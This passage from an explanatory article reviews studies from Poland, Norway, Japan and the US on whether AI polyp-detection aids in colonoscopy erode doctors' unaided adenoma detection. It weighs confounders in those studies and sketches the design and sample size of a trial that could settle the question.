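Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues also list the increase as a possible confounder. The increase may be less serious than it looks, because the counts cover only diagnostic examinations, some of which presumably replaced screening examinations by the same doctors. Doctors inspect the bowel while withdrawing the camera, so withdrawal times would have shown whether they were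 hurrying, but the researchers had no data on them.

The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Across the study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients dropped by 10 percentage points, the detection rate would drop by about

0.10 × (35.6 − 14.8) ≈ 2.1 points.

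The age mix would therefore have to shift by nearly 30 points to explain the whole drop, which is far more than the median ages suggest. The additional men should have raised the detection rate slightly. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI was introduced, almost the same as without the adjustment. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, and patients from a waiting list may have been at lower risk in ways that nobody recorded.

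The choice of which examinations went without the aid is a smaller problem, because it depended on the date and doctors could not save the aid for difficult patients. The aided and unaided examinations of that winter are therefore comparable with each other, but the patients in both groups may still differ from those of the previous autumn.

The aided examinations make the results harder to interpret. In 20 randomised trials, such aids raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. In Poland, the doctors found adenomas less often with the aid (25.3%) than they had without it in the autumn (28.4%), although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the aid made up for only part of what the doctors had lost. They add that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if doctors in them also did worse than usual whenever the aid was off.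 But a change in patients or working conditions would also have lowered both winter rates, and this explanation fits the data equally well.

In comments to The Hospitalist, the researchers argued that a fall in several centres and among most of the doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour. They also chose a short period because experienced doctors were unlikely to change much on their own in a few months. This makes a slow drift in skill an unlikely explanation. Neither argument rules out the season or a policy that changed on 1 January, since either could affect all four centres at once.

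### Lost skill or a new habit

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that doctors who rely on the aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it.

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because these doctors worked unaided on many days throughout the winter, unlike the airline pilots who had not navigated by radio beacon for years. If the effect is real, the doctors had probably started to search differently. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the aid was on. In a similar experiment on mammograms, readers detected less when they expected AI support.

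The journal printed several letters about the study in December 2025. Levartovsky and Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, argued that doctors who use the aid wait for its markers instead of searching systematically. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) were less worried. They described a "skill reallocation", in which doctors might spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing every fold of the bowel and judging what they find. They considered this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the aid is missing or wrong. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without the aid, and scheduling regular periods with it switched off.

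Measuring doctors' unaided performance separately is sensible whatever caused the fall. The Polish results give less support to switching the aid off regularly, because the centres were already doing that. If the aid caused the fall, frequent unaided days did not prevent it. Doctors might need feedback on what they missed, or might need to deliberately return to a full search pattern on those days.

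In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for controlled trials to test whether the effect was real.

### Norway: after the aid is gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without an AI aid, then with one, and then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp and judged it to be at least 5 mm across.

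| | Before | With the aid | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting rate. Most of the less experienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. Doctors with lower rates had done a smaller share of the examinations in the last phase.

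These results do not rule out a moderate loss of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. The 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio (the odds of a find after the aid was removed divided by the odds before) runs from 0.76 to 1.12. Their starting rate was 28.3%, which is odds of 0.283 / 0.717 ≈ 0.395. At the interval's lower limit, the odds would fall to 0.76 × 0.395 ≈ 0.300, which is a rate of 0.300 / 1.300 ≈ 23%.

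Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore disappear after a doctor stops using the aid. The Norwegian design could easily miss a brief decline, because it averaged all the examinations after removal, including those done after the doctor had readjusted.

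The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the aid than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and rarely used it, which would have given them little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase fell on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the aid was removed.

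### Japan: three years of switching between rooms

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed an aid in half of the endoscopy rooms at a Japanese hospital and followed the results from January 2021 to December 2023 (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Their analysis covered 4,712 patients, half of them examined with the aid and matched on recorded characteristics to the other half. Fifty-three doctors took part, according to an author commentary (2026), and as in Poland, they worked both with and without the aid.

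Okumura and colleagues tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves one way when an examination finds an adenoma and the other way when it doesn't. A lasting change in the detection rate changes the slope of this total. Detection without the aid did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients beforehand continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same.

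This is the best evidence against a lasting loss, because it covers three years of mixed use rather than three months. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, and no group worked entirely without the aid. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but notes that they come from a single centre and that the team included developers of the software.

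Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed to another result, that doctors found more invasive cancers without the aid than with it. They suggested that the aid might distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers without the aid and 16 with it) and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so large that an aid would hardly affect whether a doctor saw them. They thought unrecorded differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. If they are right, the matching did not make the two groups fully alike, which also weakens the comparison of detection rates.

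### Doctors who trained with the aid

A Polish study contradicted the idea that trainees might be more vulnerable because they could come to depend on the markers before they learn to search for themselves. The study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared three doctors who had trained with an aid with three who had trained without one. After at least 500 supervised examinations, all six worked unaided, and the researchers analysed each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations.

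Those who had trained with the aid found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% compared with 7.1%). Orzeszko and colleagues think that checking frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to look more carefully.

With 6,000 patients, the difference is statistically significant, but the comparison is between only three doctors and three others. There are 20 ways to choose three doctors out of six, so even if the aid had no effect, chance would put the three most talented in the AI group one time in 20. The trainees also had different mentors, and nobody had measured their detection rates during training.

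Larger studies of trainees usually do not withdraw the aid. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pools randomised trials that compare aided with unaided examinations. Such trials can show how much the aid helps, but not how well a trainee would manage after losing it.

### A trial that could settle it

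None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the aid for months. A trial could do this at several hospitals during the same period and then test both groups without it in the same weeks, so that a suspended screening programme or a busy winter would affect both groups equally.

Budzyń and colleagues recommend a randomised crossover trial, in which each group later switches to the other condition. This design needs fewer doctors because each serves as his or her own comparison. However, habits from the first period may carry over into the second, and this is the effect the trial is meant to detect. The results from before the switch would therefore be the most reliable.

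To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the trial would need about

7.85 × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / 0.06² ≈ 820

unaided examinations in each group, if all examinations were independent. They are not, because some doctors are consistently better than others. The usual correction multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's results are. With 50 examinations each and an invented ρ of 0.02, the number nearly doubles to about 1,630, or 33 doctors per group. That is more doctors in each group than the Polish study had altogether.

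Health services could include such a test when they introduce new equipment. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the US Veterans Health Administration put an AI aid into 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 others. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the aid and fell slightly at the others, from 51.8% to 51.1%. The comparison facilities show what would probably have happened without the aid, which the Polish study could not show. An accompanying editorial warned that the aid might hide gaps in trainees' skills until somebody removed it. Switching it off for a few weeks at some of the 42 facilities, and comparing their results with those from the 97 facilities without it over the same weeks, would reveal such gaps.

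A study should test doctors without the aid on some days during the period when they normally use it, as in Poland, then in the first week after its removal and again several months later. If their performance fell only in the first two tests, that would suggest a habit they can drop. If the fall persisted for months, they would probably need retraining.
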